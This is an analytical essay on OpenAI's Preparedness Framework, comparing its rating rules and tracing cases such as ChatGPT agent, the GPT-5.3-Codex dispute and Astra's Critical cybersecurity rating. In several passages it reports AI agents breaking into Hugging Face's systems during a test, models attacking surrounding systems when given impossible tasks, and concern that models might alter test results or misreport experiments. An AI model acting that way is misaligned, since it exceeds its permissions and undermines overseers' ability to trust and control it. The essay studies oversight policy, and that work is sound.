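The last criterion is probably the hardest for persuasion to meet. Propaganda tends to work gradually, and people can rebut it. In OpenAI's study of GPT-4o's voice, most of the effect on listeners had disappeared within a week. But this criterion also excludes some serious harms. A campaign that slowly destroyed trust in elections might do lasting damage even if no one could identify when it became irreversible.

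The measurability criterion gives OpenAI less reason to track a dangerous capability that it can't test well, even though poor tests don't make the capability any safer. Research categories partly address this problem, since OpenAI can put a risk in one while it develops better tests. It did so with nuclear weapons but not with persuasion.

OpenAI instead handles persuasion through the Model Spec, its document on how models should behave, and through restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying. It also investigates influence operations that use its products. OpenAI argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and gave as examples its work on labeling the origin of digital content and its support for state laws on the subject.

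These measures may well do more against ordinary propaganda than a threshold that no model had come close to reaching. An investigator can find a network of fake accounts whether the model behind it is rated Medium or High. But usage policies bind only the people who use OpenAI's services. Under the second version, a model's persuasive ability alone can no longer delay its release or trigger stronger protection against theft.

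Mowshowitz objected to the removal of the persuasion category. The published ratings suggest that the removal had little immediate effect, because persuasion had never blocked a model and had decided only GPT-4o's overall rating. They also give little support to the suspicion that OpenAI removed the category to release a particular model, since the tests in February had not found models far better than humans at persuasion, which OpenAI took to mean above the 95th percentile. But the removal took away a safeguard against later models. If one could change opinion across a whole country, the framework would no longer require OpenAI to hold it back, though the company's leadership could still decide to do so.

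### The case for keeping Low and Medium

Mowshowitz also objected to the loss of the two lower levels. The best reason to keep them is to give people outside the company some warning. When deep research reached Medium in cybersecurity, OpenAI announced that it would build a realistic practice network to test whole attacks, expand its set of hacking problems and prepare safeguards for High. A lawmaker or a hospital's security team could have taken this as a reason to prepare too. With only two levels, the first official change in a category comes when the model is already High.

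OpenAI can reply that the lower levels gave poor warning. The CBRN rating stayed at Medium from o1-preview to deep research, and readers learned that the models were close to High from a sentence in the text. Test scores can show more precisely how close a model is, and OpenAI still promises to publish the results of its capability tests in each tracked category for major releases, though it may redact or summarize them. But a score is a useful warning only if readers also know which score would count as High. Publishing both the scores and that threshold would serve outsiders better than restoring Medium, because they could see a model approaching High instead of learning only that it had reached Medium.

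### Whether the new commitments are weaker

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, found the new structure more sensible than the old one but thought the commitments were weak. Much in the text supports both judgments.

The beta's limit on release was fairly definite. The second version requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently." It lists many possible safeguards, which it describes as illustrative. OpenAI will work with outside testers if they are available and it decides a release warrants it, and it has given safety drills a lower priority. The company's leadership still makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk.

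Much of this was already true of the beta, including leadership's power and the conditions on outside audits. The old release limit was also less strict than it looked, because a model could pass it by refusing test questions. A careful Safeguards Report could provide better evidence by showing that determined attackers fail to get dangerous help. But an outsider could have checked the old limit against a published level, while judging whether safeguards are sufficient requires evidence that OpenAI may keep partly private.

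Under the most contested commitment, OpenAI may lower its requirements in a tracked category if another developer releases a model that is High or Critical in that category without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

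The argument for this clause is that strict safeguards on one model prevent little harm if attackers can get the same help from another. How much harm they prevent depends on which model attackers use. In a made-up example, a competitor's safeguards stop 50% of attempts at misuse and OpenAI's stop 95%. If attackers divide their attempts equally between the two models, 27.5% succeed. If OpenAI then relaxes its safeguards until they stop only 51%, 49.5% succeed. But if every attacker keeps using the competitor's model, half of the attempts succeed whatever OpenAI does. To show that it had met its first condition, OpenAI would therefore need to know a lot about which models attackers use and whether they would switch.

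The requirement to remain more protective than the competitor is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. It ensures that OpenAI won't be the least careful developer, but it lets the least careful one determine how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards. The clause does apply to only one category at a time, so a reckless release in biology wouldn't justify weaker safeguards in cybersecurity.

Competitors' models can also affect how the SAG judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, because one factor it considers is the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI doesn't repeat the three conditions for this judgment, though it may intend them to apply. If they don't apply, the SAG could accept somewhat weaker safeguards because of a competitor's release without OpenAI acknowledging it publicly.

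## Cases in which one category was enough to act

Three months after OpenAI began using the second version of its framework, one category required extra safeguards for the first time. Over the next sixteen months, the company's models reached High in all three categories and Critical in cybersecurity, and it released models at each level.

### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent, released on July 17, 2025, combined deep research's ability to write long reports with Operator's control of a web browser. It could also run code and read a user's files in services such as Google Drive. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, but acknowledged having no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The model stayed below High in cybersecurity and self-improvement. OpenAI dates its first High model in cybersecurity to February 2026, and its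 first released model at High in self-improvement to November 2026.

A High rating in one of three categories was enough for OpenAI to activate safeguards, even though it couldn't confirm the rating. Under version 2, a High rating in biology and chemistry requires security controls against theft, and protections against misuse before outside release. A rule that needed High ratings in two of the three categories would not have required these safeguards.

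The rating didn't visibly delay the product, perhaps because OpenAI had already begun preparing. In June 2025, as its models approached the biology threshold, OpenAI had set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security.

In the Astra system card, OpenAI explains how it expects its biology safeguards to work: the model refuses dangerous requests, separate systems block answers that get through, and the company bans some accounts. OpenAI worries less about any one dangerous answer, because it thinks an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help across several steps. That reasoning suits the High level, which concerns novices, but an expert who lacks only one piece of knowledge might need only one answer.

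OpenAI also added protections to ChatGPT agent because it could run code and would reach more people than Operator had, not because of its level in any risk category. Unlike the beta, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to release the product without first lowering its risk level to Medium.

### From one High to two

The next case was in cybersecurity. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that its models' scores on hacking-contest problems had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. The company was already planning as though each new model could reach High in that category.

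OpenAI reports that it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. The model was GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose release later led to a dispute over the framework's rules. As with ChatGPT agent, the company acted because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described the first general-purpose model with protections for High cybersecurity, which build on those for GPT-5.3-Codex.

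By the summer, OpenAI was rating even its cheaper models High in two categories. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the same levels to all three models it covers, Sol, Terra and Luna (listed from most to least capable). The table shows the levels from then on.

| Model | Biological and chemical | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, July 2026 | High | High | Below High |
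| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | High | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, September 2026 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | High | Critical | High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, November 2026 | High | Critical | Below High |

A second High rating changes what OpenAI has to do, although it wouldn't have changed an overall rating. High cybersecurity requires safeguards against a model causing harm on its own, and version 2 doesn't list those safeguards for High biology.

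OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the US government asked for a limited preview. The model's ratings were the same in the preview as at the wider release in July, so they can't be the reason access was narrower at first.

GPT-6 Sol and Luna had the same levels as the GPT-5.6 models, and OpenAI gave them the same safeguards, although Astra, the most capable GPT-6 model, needed much stronger ones.

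### Astra's Critical rating

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached that conclusion the night before. The company expanded its testing of safeguards and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It confirmed the Critical level on September 1 and released the model on September 3, with limits on who could use its most advanced cybersecurity skills.

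Astra's other two levels were lower. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution after mixed test results. In self-improvement, Astra found the cause of 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which was below the company's indicative threshold for High.

A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity either by exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems or by carrying out new kinds of attack when given a general goal. Meeting one of these criteria is enough for the category, just as one category is enough to set the model's overall rating.

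OpenAI's main evidence came from laboratory tests on real software. Its experts gave Astra a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and supervised without contributing ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

Irregular, a security company that tested Astra separately, got less decisive results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the company saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

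Two successful laboratory tests are a small sample for a threshold that refers to "many" systems. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have used Irregular's results to argue that Astra was still High. OpenAI chose Critical anyway, which suggests that the commercial cost of that rating did not determine its decision.

A later test supports the choice. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran several models on its hardest simulation of an attack on a company's network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute mistakenly gave the models extra access at the start, so the results don't show that Astra could have broken in from outside.

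### Two reasons for pausing

In July 2026, before OpenAI publicly expressed any doubts about Astra's level, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused work because of the break-in and then paused more because of Astra's rating, and the two pauses are easy to confuse.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) gives both events as reasons for the general slowdown. The company's September 1 post separates them more clearly. Some of the paused work was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

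| What OpenAI paused | Reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The break-in | OpenAI soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some of Astra's training | The break-in | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls after two weeks |
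| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Mainly the break-in, though OpenAI also cited Astra's possible Critical level | OpenAI restarted it on August 28 |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | The rating | Many tasks were still on hold on August 18 |

The rating also affected work beyond Astra. OpenAI applied its strictest security requirements to all its other cybersecurity work and gave safety and alignment research priority in the move to the new environments. Without that priority, the pause could have delayed this research.

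It is hard to know how much the rating delayed Astra's release. OpenAI reported delaying parts of the model's development and release, but it had not announced a launch date to measure the delay against. The delay was at most the 27 days from August 7 to September 3. It may have been much shorter, since Astra would have needed more training and testing anyway, and the break-in had already led OpenAI to rebuild some of its research systems.

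The break-in also exposed a weakness in relying on ratings. A company has to test a model before rating it, and in this case the damage happened during the test. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it underestimated what the model could do. The any-one trigger doesn't apply at that stage because no category has a level yet.

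### Why OpenAI released a Critical model

Version 2 does not forbid the release of Critical models. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a Critical model's risks during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model, and it applies a similar test before release. For Astra, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal Safeguards Report, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The system card includes a public summary of that report, without details that might help attackers.

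Much of the case for release depends on who gets access to which capabilities. The ordinary version of Astra completed only 2.4% of the tasks in a test of writing demonstration attacks, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is serious. The version available through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's program for vetted defenders, completed 92%. The underlying ability is much the same in both, so the public's protection depends on refusals, other safeguards and vetting.

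OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first and planned to open Daybreak Blue to more defenders afterward. In its ordinary form, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of harmful cybersecurity requests written to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI designed the requests to defeat earlier models. Four outside companies looked for ways around the full set of safeguards and found none serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI found new weaknesses in its own searches and addressed them.

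OpenAI also had to consider harm that Astra might cause without a malicious user. OpenAI recreated the conditions of the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, using tasks that were extremely hard or impossible to complete honestly. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings.

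OpenAI released Astra two days after designating it Critical, but most of the preparation came earlier. The company had treated Critical as possible from August 7, which gave it 25 days to strengthen its safeguards before it confirmed the level. If it had waited for confirmation, it would have had to begin that work in September or release Astra with protections designed for High.

In the same post, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and announced that its safeguards were sufficient. It published the detailed evidence two days later, when it released the model. Government agencies and selected organizations could test Astra before the release, but other researchers had no chance to question OpenAI's reasoning until the public had access.

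### What the cybersecurity rating left alone

Astra's biology safeguards stayed at the standard for High. Under the highest-category rule, its overall rating would have been Critical, and someone who saw only that rating might have expected the strongest protections in every category. OpenAI was preparing for a future model to reach Critical in biology and had held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts. But it didn't require Critical-level biology protections for Astra. Astra was below High in self-improvement, so that category added no requirements.

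The response still reached well beyond cybersecurity. OpenAI began monitoring Astra for unauthorized actions whenever the model used tools in most of its products, whatever the task. The company warned that the monitoring might interrupt legitimate tasks with no obvious connection to security, particularly long ones. Separate thresholds allow targeted safeguards, but some dangers require general ones, because a model that might attack a computer system on its own initiative could do so during an unrelated task, such as organizing someone's files.

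False alarms do harm here too. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin argued that the same abilities could make attackers more effective without appropriate safeguards. Both effects are real, and giving vetted defenders wider access is a reasonable compromise if the vetting works, but it does little for a small hospital or town government that can't easily apply.

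### Would the beta have blocked Astra?

Under the beta, OpenAI could have continued developing Astra only if it tested at High or below with its safeguards on, and released it only if it tested at Medium or below. OpenAI would also have needed dependable evidence that the model wouldn't start Critical-level tasks unprompted.

Astra might have passed, because a model that completes 2.4% of attack-writing tasks could plausibly test at Medium or even Low. The version for vetted defenders appears to be well above Medium, but the beta allowed OpenAI to count restricted access as a mitigation. The test of whether Astra would attack surrounding systems could have been part of the evidence about unprompted behavior.

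The main difference is that, to release Astra under the beta, OpenAI would have had to rate the model Medium or below in cybersecurity after safeguards. Under version 2, OpenAI can say that Astra is Critical and that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is more candid about the model's abilities but harder for outsiders to check.

Version 2 of the framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model only until it has specified protections that meet a Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown, but OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra. Some training and evaluations continued because they met the new security requirements. This complies with version 2 if those requirements amounted to a Critical standard when work continued. OpenAI specifies that standard itself, so outsiders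 have little basis for checking whether they did.

Some lawmakers wanted a stronger check than a company's own policy. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), published three days after the first Astra announcement, describes a push in Congress for an "AI Kill Switch" bill after security incidents involving models from several companies.

### The rewrite of the framework

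On August 18, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) explains that models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds that the company had once only imagined. According to OpenAI's post, the revision is meant to bring the company's safeguards together across training and deployment and to better reflect future models and their operating environments. The post doesn't mention changing how categories count or bringing back an overall rating.

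OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17, still assesses the same three tracked categories separately.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools if a model is at least as capable as Sol. This rule depends on a model's general capability, so it applies even if no category has reached a particular level. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. When OpenAI concluded on August 7 that Astra might be Critical, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

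OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to employee use and again before public release. Reviewers consider whether all the protections together are adequate for the model's capabilities and the access it will have. OpenAI wrote that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and did not attribute that decision to a level in any category.

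If the rewritten framework follows this practice, a High or Critical level will still require safeguards, but safeguards could also be required without one. That would partly fix the problem the break-in exposed, because protections would already be in place when testing begins. It would also give OpenAI more discretion, since "as capable as Sol" is harder for an outsider to check than a written threshold.

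It is also unclear how many people at OpenAI work on the ratings. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month before Astra's rating. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### Critical models after Astra

OpenAI released its next Critical-rated models under very different conditions of access. On November 5, it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that the browser's maker classified as high severity. Twelve days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, also rated Critical, to the public.

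PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* objects that OpenAI restricted one model as too risky, then began selling comparable capabilities to the public two weeks later. It concludes that banks must now assume attackers have the same tools as defenders. But the models will not do the same things for both groups, because OpenAI planned to offer GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to customers it had separately approved for advanced security work. PYMNTS is right, though, that the public version has the underlying capabilities. A bank's safety therefore depends on OpenAI's safeguards, which the bank cannot fully inspect.

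Those safeguards don't necessarily improve with each model. OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models were worse in some respects at resisting attempts to get around their training, and adjusted their refusals to compensate. The models' levels in cybersecurity and biology were the same as Astra's, so a reader couldn't have learned of the problem from those ratings.

The main change in the ratings was in self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) points out that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol differ only in this category. An overall rating would have hidden the difference, because both models would have been rated Critical, like GPT-6 Astra before them.

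Version 2 lists only security controls for High self-improvement. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI also expanded its monitoring for unauthorized behavior and strengthened the containment of models during internal training and testing. It worried that a model helping with research might alter test results or give misleading accounts of experiments, which could make later models less safe without causing immediate harm.

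In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for admitting that the model had reached High instead of avoiding the question, but he did not expect the company's precautions to be enough when they mattered most. He considered self-improvement the most important of the three categories for predicting what will happen and deciding how to respond.

He also suggested that the scale may need a level above Critical. He thought GPT-6.2 Astra was moderately better at cybersecurity than GPT-6 Astra, though Irregular's tests showed no improvement. The rating couldn't have risen either way. A higher level would be useful only if it required more than Critical does, such as keeping a model inside the company.

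Mowshowitz doubted that GPT-6.2 Astra was Critical in biology but was not certain, and wrote that he would have worried more if the model were not already Critical in cybersecurity. Some protections cover both dangers, including security against theft and the systems that monitor users. But a Critical level in cybersecurity doesn't give a model Critical-level safeguards in biology. OpenAI kept GPT-6.2 Astra at High in biology, and if that level was too low, the model would have weaker biological protections than it needed.

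## When the danger lies in a combination of capabilities

If a model is Medium in every category, the highest-category rule rates it Medium, even if its skills together let it do something dangerous that no single Medium skill would allow. The any-one trigger can miss the same danger because it compares each category only with its own cut-off. Averaging the levels doesn't help either, because an average can't exceed the highest level.

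OpenAI acknowledged in the beta that its risk categories "are likely to interact with each other." It had grouped the risks partly for operational efficiency and partly to keep the list short. It also called autonomy a prerequisite for a model to improve itself, gather resources or copy itself out of the company's control. But none of the beta's safety baselines depends on a combination of categories. Even if every catastrophe had to involve at least one of the four categories, OpenAI could still release a model that was rated no higher than Medium in any of them but could cause a catastrophe by combining its skills.

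### An intrusion that needs three skills

Suppose an attack on a company's network has three stages. The attacker persuades an employee to hand over a login, uses it to get in and exploit weaknesses in the internal systems, and then keeps the operation going for days, adapting whenever something fails. Two invented models attempt it under the beta:

| Model | Cybersecurity | CBRN | Persuasion | Autonomy | Overall |
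|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | Medium, just below High | Low | Medium, just below High | Medium, just below High | Medium |
| Specialist | High | Low | Low | Medium, barely | High |

(The specialist is Medium in autonomy because a model that can develop exploits without help could presumably complete the well-specified coding tasks that define that level.)

Suppose, for illustration, that the generalist has a 60% chance of completing each stage. The specialist has a 5% chance of persuading the employee, a 95% chance of completing the technical stage and a 20% chance of sustaining the operation. When an attack needs every stage to succeed, the chances multiply, so one very weak skill makes success unlikely. The generalist succeeds 21.6% of the time (0.6³) and the specialist about 1% of the time (0.05 × 0.95 × 0.2). The rule gives the generalist the lower rating, even though it succeeds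 about 23 times as often.

Persuasion can also replace technical skill. The generalist can't reliably break into a well-defended system, but it may not have to if it can persuade an employee to let it in.

For a different attacker, the rule ranks the two models correctly. A criminal gang whose con artists and experienced operators can supply the skills a model lacks might need a model only for the technical stage, where the specialist succeeds 95% of the time and the generalist 60%. The highest level is therefore a reasonable guide to how much a model would help a capable team, but a poor one to what it could do by itself or for a lone amateur.

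A defender of the rule could answer that the category definitions already cover combinations. Under version 2, a model can reach High in cybersecurity by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. If the generalist's intrusion meets that description, the model should be rated High. But OpenAI would notice only if its tests included the combination. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that hacking-contest problems leave out phishing and false personas. It also tests the model on more realistic attacks against simulated networks, but none of the 15 scenarios it describes requires the model to deceive a person.

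The same card shows that a model's scores on separate skills don't establish whether it can complete a whole attack. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on the hacking-contest problems, and only slightly better at exploiting flaws in web applications (90% against 87%). Yet it completed 12 of the 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for the earlier model, and OpenAI saw signs of better control over long operations. By contrast, in tests by the security company Irregular, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 86% on simulated network attacks but solved none of the problems in a separate test of planning and carrying out multi-stage operations.

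### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, a disagreement arose over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The dispute was about whether one capability was enough to require a safeguard or two had to occur together.

OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" of a model at that level. The column of version 2 that contains this requirement lists no other condition, but the column beside it describes a combination of capabilities. "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability," a model that could get around OpenAI's technical controls might compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. Long-range autonomy, a research category in version 2, is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, sufficient for something like a major cyberattack, including by deceiving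 people where necessary.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards. The group read the clause as applying to any model with High cybersecurity capability, while OpenAI read it as applying only if the model also has long-range autonomy.

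| What the model has | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| High cybersecurity, no long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | Not required |
| High cybersecurity and long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |

OpenAI placed GPT-5.3-Codex in the first row. In the system card, it called its own wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before the release.

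The Midas Project has the better reading of the requirement as written. The instructions are in the safeguards column, where OpenAI limited the safeguard to large-scale internal use but set no autonomy condition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already given the same reading in April 2025, describing cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

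OpenAI's reading fits the apparent purpose of the clause, because one of the two dangers in the risk column, the one involving a misaligned model, depends on autonomy. The table of research categories could support either side. For long-range autonomy, it lists a misalignment safeguards report as the response if a model is High or Critical "in any of the Tracked Categories." If that row applies only to models with long-range autonomy, it is another "and" rule, but if it applies to all models, even a High in biology would require the report. The row is weak evidence of a firm commitment because OpenAI headed the column "Potential response."

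The difference mattered because OpenAI did not claim to have adequate safeguards of this kind. It had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but with a delay. OpenAI wrote that it could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a Safeguards Report for internal deployment. However, it thought the results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency to act in misaligned ways.

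OpenAI's case therefore rested on the model's lack of long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust tests for this capability, so it relied on substitutes and on the judgment of its experts and the Safety Advisory Group. But OpenAI also wrote in the system card that the simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy," and that US government testers saw the model continue to make progress on hard security tasks after tens of hours of analysis. Neither finding shows that the model could run a severe attack without direction, but both make that capability harder to rule out.

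OpenAI applied different burdens of proof to the two halves of its rule. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, but treated long-range autonomy as absent because its tests hadn't demonstrated it. The earlier illustration assumed detection rates of 95% with precaution and 80% without. If errors are independent and a model has both capabilities, an "and" rule with precaution only for cybersecurity would require the safeguards 76% of the time (0.95 × 0.8). Precaution for both would raise that to 90%. The "any" rule would require them 95% of the time because it needs only the cybersecurity result.

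The "and" rule has an advantage when a model really has High cybersecurity skills but no long-range autonomy. If precautionary tests wrongly find autonomy 15% of the time, the "and" rule requires the safeguards in about 14% of such cases, compared with 95% under the "any" rule. Whether it is better to require them less often depends on whether a model without long-range autonomy can do serious harm inside the company, which OpenAI and its critics had not settled.

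### California's SB 53

This disagreement involves a possible violation of SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026. The law requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and it forbids misleading statements about compliance. Nolan reports that violations could cost a company millions of dollars. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

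Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that the law requires little, because companies choose their own plans and can change them as long as they are honest about it. But enforcement can then depend on what a company meant by its plan. Companies could reinterpret inconvenient commitments if the state accepted explanations published on the day of a release, but would have a reason to write vaguer ones if it held them strictly to the text. A rule that states its conditions in one place would avoid much of this.

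It is also unclear which document the law would apply to. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that this document, not the Preparedness Framework, is its framework under the California law. The document is undated, so it doesn't establish which text was binding in February.

The dispute resumed after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, reports Johnston's view that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy. If so, the safeguards were required under either reading. Johnston's argument is strong for those models, which reportedly operated independently for days and included GPT-5.6 Sol, already rated High in cybersecurity. But it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

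In a July 20 post, OpenAI reported that an internal model designed to work autonomously for very long periods had behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access with monitoring.

The break-in fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. California sued OpenAI on November 16 on other grounds, which IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists as unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organizations' systems. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the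 suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

No court has ruled on those claims, and there appears to be no public ruling on GPT-5.3-Codex either. OpenAI has not yet published the clearer wording it promised. The disputed condition may matter less in practice because the company now requires monitoring based partly on a model's general capability. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the new monitoring system is designed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity.

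### Making a combination visible

The simplest remedy is to publish every category level. Readers would see that the generalist has three Medium ratings and might recognize that its skills complement each other. They wouldn't learn that each rating is just below High unless the company also published the scores and thresholds. Publication also wouldn't require anyone to act. OpenAI published deep research's four Medium ratings, but outsiders had no rule for deciding whether the rated capabilities were more dangerous together than separately.

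Breaking ties by the second-highest level does not help with these two models because they are not tied, as the specialist's highest level is High and the generalist's is Medium. The tie-breaker would only place the generalist above a model whose highest level was also Medium, such as one with a single Medium and three Lows.

A rule that a developer acts when a model has either one High or three Mediums would catch both the generalist and the specialist. Under the beta, it would also have caught o3-mini and deep research. Both would have been false alarms, because by OpenAI's later account neither model could pose a severe risk. The developer could count only levels just below High, but it would need a reliable way to identify them. Any count also treats all combinations alike. In the intrusion, Medium skills in cybersecurity, persuasion and autonomy reinforce one another. Replacing autonomy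 with CBRN would remove a skill the attack needs but leave the count unchanged.

Threat scenarios deal with this directly, because the developer starts from an attack and asks which skills it needs. It might then try to calculate the scenario's level from the levels it already has. Since the intrusion needs all three skills, the lowest of the three could serve as its level:

- Generalist: min(Medium, Medium, Medium) = Medium
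- Specialist: min(High, Low, Medium) = Low

Taking the minimum ranks the models correctly for the intrusion, but the generalist still doesn't reach High, because a minimum can't exceed the highest input either. The scenario needs its own test and threshold. OpenAI could build a simulated company, recruit people to play its employees, and rate a model High if it completes the intrusion. The any-one trigger would then work normally, with the scenario as an additional category.

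OpenAI has moved partway toward this in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Its second tier for loss of control requires both expert-level work on long, complex tasks and the ability to evade detection reliably. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

Testing more combinations of capabilities produces more false alarms. Four categories can combine in 11 ways (six pairs, four sets of three and one set of four), even with only one scenario for each combination. If each category and each combination had an independent 5% chance of a false crossing, the trigger would fire wrongly for 54% of harmless models. With the four categories and only three carefully chosen scenarios, the rate would be 30%, compared with 18.5% for the categories alone. A short list reduces false alarms but misses any attack that nobody thought to include.

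### A separate judgment of total risk

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies that sign its safety chapter to assess "systemic risks," meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. They must decide whether each risk they have identified "and the overall systemic risk" are acceptable, explain how their criteria support both conclusions, and include a safety margin. They may continue developing, selling or using the model only if the risks are acceptable. The Code is voluntary, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, but companies can use it to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act.

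The Code does not define overall systemic risk or give a method for combining the individual risks. The term could refer to the accumulation of separate risks. Suppose a company accepts up to a 1% yearly chance of severe harm from each risk, and a model has three independent risks of 0.9%. Each is acceptable alone, but adding them up gives about a 2.7% chance that at least one causes severe harm, which might be too much. The term could also refer to interaction, where several capabilities together open a route to harm that none of the separate estimates includes, so adding up the estimates would miss it.

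Other parts of the Code suggest that companies should look for interactions. Signatories must develop scenarios for every risk they identify. The Code defines a source of systemic risk as a factor that can cause such risk "alone or in combination with other factors," and lists hacking, persuasion, autonomy and long-term planning among the sources. It also calls for signatories to consider whether one risk could set off others. A company that followed these instructions carefully would have a good chance of noticing the generalist, but a company could also comply on paper by reviewing each risk separately and adding a sentence that the total was acceptable.

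OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as the public summary of its framework under the Code, gives no method for judging the categories' risk tiers together. Under the Code, companies give the EU's AI Office their full frameworks and a detailed justification for each model, so regulators may see reasoning that the public can't.

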